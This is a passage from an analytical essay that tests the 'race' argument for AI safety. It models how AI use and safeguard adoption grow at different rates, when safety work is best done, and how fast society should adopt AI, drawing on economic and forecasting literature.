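Suppose the critics are right that AI causes harm only when people use it, that use spreads gradually, and that each step gives people feedback and time to correct mistakes. D4 then fails as stated, because alignment has no deadline. But developing safeguards and persuading people to adopt them also takes time. If use spreads faster than the safeguards do, the amount of dangerous use rises every year.

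### Use against safeguards

Unprotected exposure is the amount of AI use multiplied by the share of it that lacks adequate safeguards. Which safeguards are adequate depends on the use. A spellchecker needs almost none, while an agent that helps run a power grid may need close monitoring, limits on its access and good evidence that it is aligned.

The example below is another original illustration with invented numbers. If use grows by 50% a year and the unprotected share falls by 20% a year, exposure changes each year by a factor of

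1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

If AI use grows by 50% a year and the share of use that is unprotected falls by 20% a year, exposure, the total amount of unprotected use, grows by 20% a year. After five years the unprotected share has fallen by two thirds, but exposure is 2.5 times what it was. If use grows by a fraction g each year, exposure shrinks only if the unprotected share falls by more than g/(1 + g) each year. That means more than a third a year when use grows by 50%, and more than half when use doubles every year. Even without a fixed deadline, danger grows if protection spreads too slowly to keep up with use.

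Critics can fairly reply that use can't grow by 50% a year forever. Suppose it starts at 5% of its maximum, grows at that rate until it reaches the maximum after 7.4 years, and then stays level. Suppose also that the hazard rate is proportional to exposure and starts at 0.01 a year.

| Yearly fall in the unprotected share | Highest exposure compared with the start | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens |
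|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 times | 68% |
| 20% | 3.8 times | 28% |
| 33.3% | No increase | 9% |
| 40% | No increase | 6% |

A society can fall behind for seven years and still catch up once use stops growing, which partly supports the critics. But the speed of the safeguards makes a large difference, even though diffusion is identical in every row.

The table also assumes that the unprotected share keeps falling towards zero, which is optimistic, because the last people to adopt safeguards will probably be the least cautious. If the share stopped falling at a twentieth of its original level, exposure at full use would be the same as at the start. The hazard would stay at 0.01 a year, which implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

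Nobody has measured either rate well. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of the companies used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had mature governance for autonomous agents. This suggests that the unprotected share is large, but it doesn't show whether that share is falling, and counting firms gives little indication of how dangerous each firm's use is.

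Safeguards can also go out of date. Gan allows for this in a variant of the model of hazard and safety research. When capability rises by an amount ΔF, the fraction of existing safety knowledge that remains useful is

e^(−dΔF),

where d measures how badly old knowledge transfers to new systems. If d = ln 2, half of it survives each unit of capability. Gan's main scenario sets d to zero, so nothing is lost.

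In this variant, if researchers add a units of safety knowledge a year while capability rises by v units a year, useful knowledge levels off at a/(dv), where new findings only just replace the ones that stop working. Doubling the rate at which capability rises halves that level, however long the researchers keep working.

OpenAI's four-year plan for alignment suited a problem that could be solved once, by a deadline. If safety knowledge decays like this, a team that solved alignment in year four would have to keep solving it in later years.

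However, partial and late work is worth much more than it would be under a strict deadline. Its value falls with delay, but there is no year when it suddenly becomes useless. In the row where the unprotected share falls by 20% a year, a safeguard that permanently protects a tenth of the remaining unprotected uses lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.4 percentage points if it arrives at the start, by a little over 1 point if it arrives when use peaks, and by 0.2 points if it arrives in year 15.

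### When to do the work

Even if nobody knows the deadline, or there isn't one, people have to decide what to work on first. The philosopher Toby Ord considered this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that distant threats are hard to see clearly. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

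Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing course helps more before people have gone far in the wrong direction. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each stage finished before the next can start, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

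He thought it quite plausible that direct research at the time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra person makes more difference. He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps about as much as going from 100 to 200.

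He compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He multiplies three ratios to get the value of the first relative to the second. The figures are median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median guess |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work if AI comes soon, relative to later | 1.5 |
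| Total effort the problem will receive if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 |

The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later case, even though the early case is much less likely. Cotton-Barratt then assumes instead that work today attracts more work tomorrow and the field keeps growing exponentially. Under that assumption, work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

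The guesses are shaky because only five people estimated the total effort, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Even so, the exercise is a useful correction to the idea that people should plan only for the most likely date.

Ord accepted the point in a note added to his essay, and returned to the subject in 2026 in *Broad Timelines*. He estimates when AI will be able to take over the world if misaligned and will double the rate of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but worries that people already working on AI risk may be betting on one rather than only hedging against it. They could then neglect work that takes many years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

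He also warns against naming a single year, because people will dismiss the whole concern when that year passes without incident. Kokotajlo, for example, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then.

If there is no date at all, nearsightedness matters less, at least for safeguards on AI that people already use, because researchers can examine those systems and see what goes wrong. The case for building up the field gets stronger if exposure will need managing for decades. A race of rates therefore favours working on safeguards and building up the field now, and gives less support to dropping long-term work for a final sprint.

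### Adoption speed as a choice

The discussion so far has taken the growth of AI use as given, but governments can influence it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each of those suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

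Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year is mildly good news. Let μ be the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η the chance that a sector can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only when the extra output per year is greater than

μ × λ × η × (lifetime cost of being stuck).

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 0.05 and η is 0.5, so the cost of being stuck is multiplied by their product, 0.005. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors where the potential damage is small should therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until people are fairly confident that adoption is safe. Irreversible harm favours slower adoption because waiting gives up some output but keeps open the option of never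 adopting.

A better technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes the possible damage grow faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

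That comparison depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4% a year. At that rate, a stream of damage that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71, while one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500. The 60-year figure comes from a growth rate just below the discount rate, so it shouldn't be read as a recommendation for AI.

The result also reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the same happens if damage doesn't grow with capability. They think it's more natural to assume that damage from AI does grow with capability. That seems right for misuse and misalignment, since a more capable system can do more harm.

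Firms in the model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for a social media company and terrible for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. If that is impractical, a government could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risks.

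Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow diffusion, but in this model governments may have to bring it about. The critics expect AI to take decades to spread, which is roughly the optimal pace in the model when potential damage is large. If they are right about the pace, governments may have little left to do, except where the boldest adopters are moving much faster. Some firms may also hold back, though to protect their investments rather than the public. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that rapid progress can make it sensible for a company to run small trials and delay full deployment, because whatever it installs now may not benefit much from later improvements.

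The case for slow adoption depends on how people learn whether AI is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn this as time passes, however little they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that many harms appear only in real use. If people learn by using AI, and can stop when it proves harmful, faster adoption has the advantage of revealing harms sooner.

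An example based on his model shows why reversibility matters. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each period. The first period loses 0.2 on average. If people then learn whether the technology is harmful and can abandon it if it is, the second period gains 0.7 on average, so adopting was worthwhile overall. If they can't abandon it, the second period loses another 0.2 on average, and not adopting would have been better.

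Gans has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which societies have faced before. His argument supports G3 for those harms, but it gives little reason to worry less about a catastrophe that leaves no second period in which to use the lesson.

Regulators have options between full release and none. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released to the public immediately or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to release or withdraw it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers limits on scale that change as evidence comes in. It adds that slow growth gives people time to build protections as well as to learn, and that harms may be harder to mitigate once a technology operates at large scale. Slower adoption therefore limits exposure in two ways,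 by slowing the growth of use and by making the unprotected share fall faster.

All these models are about adoption, and gradual adoption would not slow down a laboratory that tests a dangerous system before anyone else can use it.

### Centralised control and final failures

Critics also object to the word "race" itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Someone who thinks the deadline is two years away has a reason to put AI under the control of a few companies or a security agency, and to decide there is no time for objections. If the emergency never comes, that concentration of power may remain, and could even become one of the gradual losses that people can't reverse.

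This objection is strong against confident calendar deadlines but weaker against a race of rates, because safeguards have to reach thousands of organisations and a central authority can't do all of that for them. But an open-ended race could also be used to justify permanent emergency controls, so dropping the date doesn't completely remove the danger.

"Race" is also ambiguous. Governments often mean a race against other countries, and trying to win that race may increase exposure. Jackson thinks even this competition may lack a clear finish line. He uses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's contrast between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to put it to use. He argues that a country that loses the sprint could still end up ahead of its rivals if it suffers fewer damaging accidents. That gives a government a selfish reason to care about safeguards, but only against accidents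 it expects to survive.

Defenders of the deadline argument object that comparing rates understates the problem, because exposure counts every unprotected use as equally dangerous. If 1,000 AI systems lack safeguards and people protect 900 of them, exposure falls by 90%. But if nearly all the danger comes from one of the remaining 100, the hazard has hardly changed.

Danger per use may also rise with capability. If it doubled every year while use grew by 50% a year, the hazard would fall only if the unprotected share shrank by more than two thirds a year. Even in the best row of the first table, where exposure falls from the first day, there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

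The critics can answer that a final failure contradicts G3, which this comparison assumed. They are right, so the defenders' objection amounts to not accepting G3 for the worst cases. A weighted measure of exposure could account for some exposure being more dangerous than the rest, but it could not account for a first mistake that nobody survives.

### Which premises each version needs

The versions of the race argument that survive need different parts of the original.

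| Version | D1: irreversible catastrophe is possible | D2: AI reaches the dangerous level at some date | D3: mistakes from then on can't be corrected | What replaces D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of rates | No, serious harm is enough | No, growing use is enough | No | Safeguards must spread fast enough to shrink exposure |
| Slower adoption to allow learning | Partly, lasting damage is enough | No | For some mistakes | People should learn more before they expand the most dangerous uses |
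| Effective deadline | Yes, though misalignment needn't be the cause | No, a high enough hazard is enough | Only for the catastrophe itself | Most safeguards must exist before most of the risk has built up |
| One final failure | Yes | Yes, but nobody has to know the date | For at least one mistake | Safeguards must exist before anyone runs a system that could cause it |

The race of rates, in which use grows faster than safeguards, is the hardest version of the deadline argument to reject, because it is compatible with everything the critics believe about diffusion. It also proves the least, since it doesn't establish that the harm would be catastrophic, or that the missing safeguard is alignment rather than better monitoring or tighter limits on access. Anyone who concludes from it that alignment research is urgent also has to argue that other safeguards won't be enough.

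The version based on one final failure is much closer to Yudkowsky's. It keeps D3 for the mistake that matters. Slow adoption then helps only if people use the extra time before they run the dangerous system.
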